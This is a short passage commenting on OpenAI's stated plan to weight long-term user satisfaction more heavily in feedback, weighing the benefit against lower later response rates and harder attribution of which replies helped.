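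OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when it uses feedback. This addresses the right problem, because a user can judge advice better after acting on it. But fewer people are likely to answer a question asked weeks later, and by then it is harder to tell which of the model's replies helped them.
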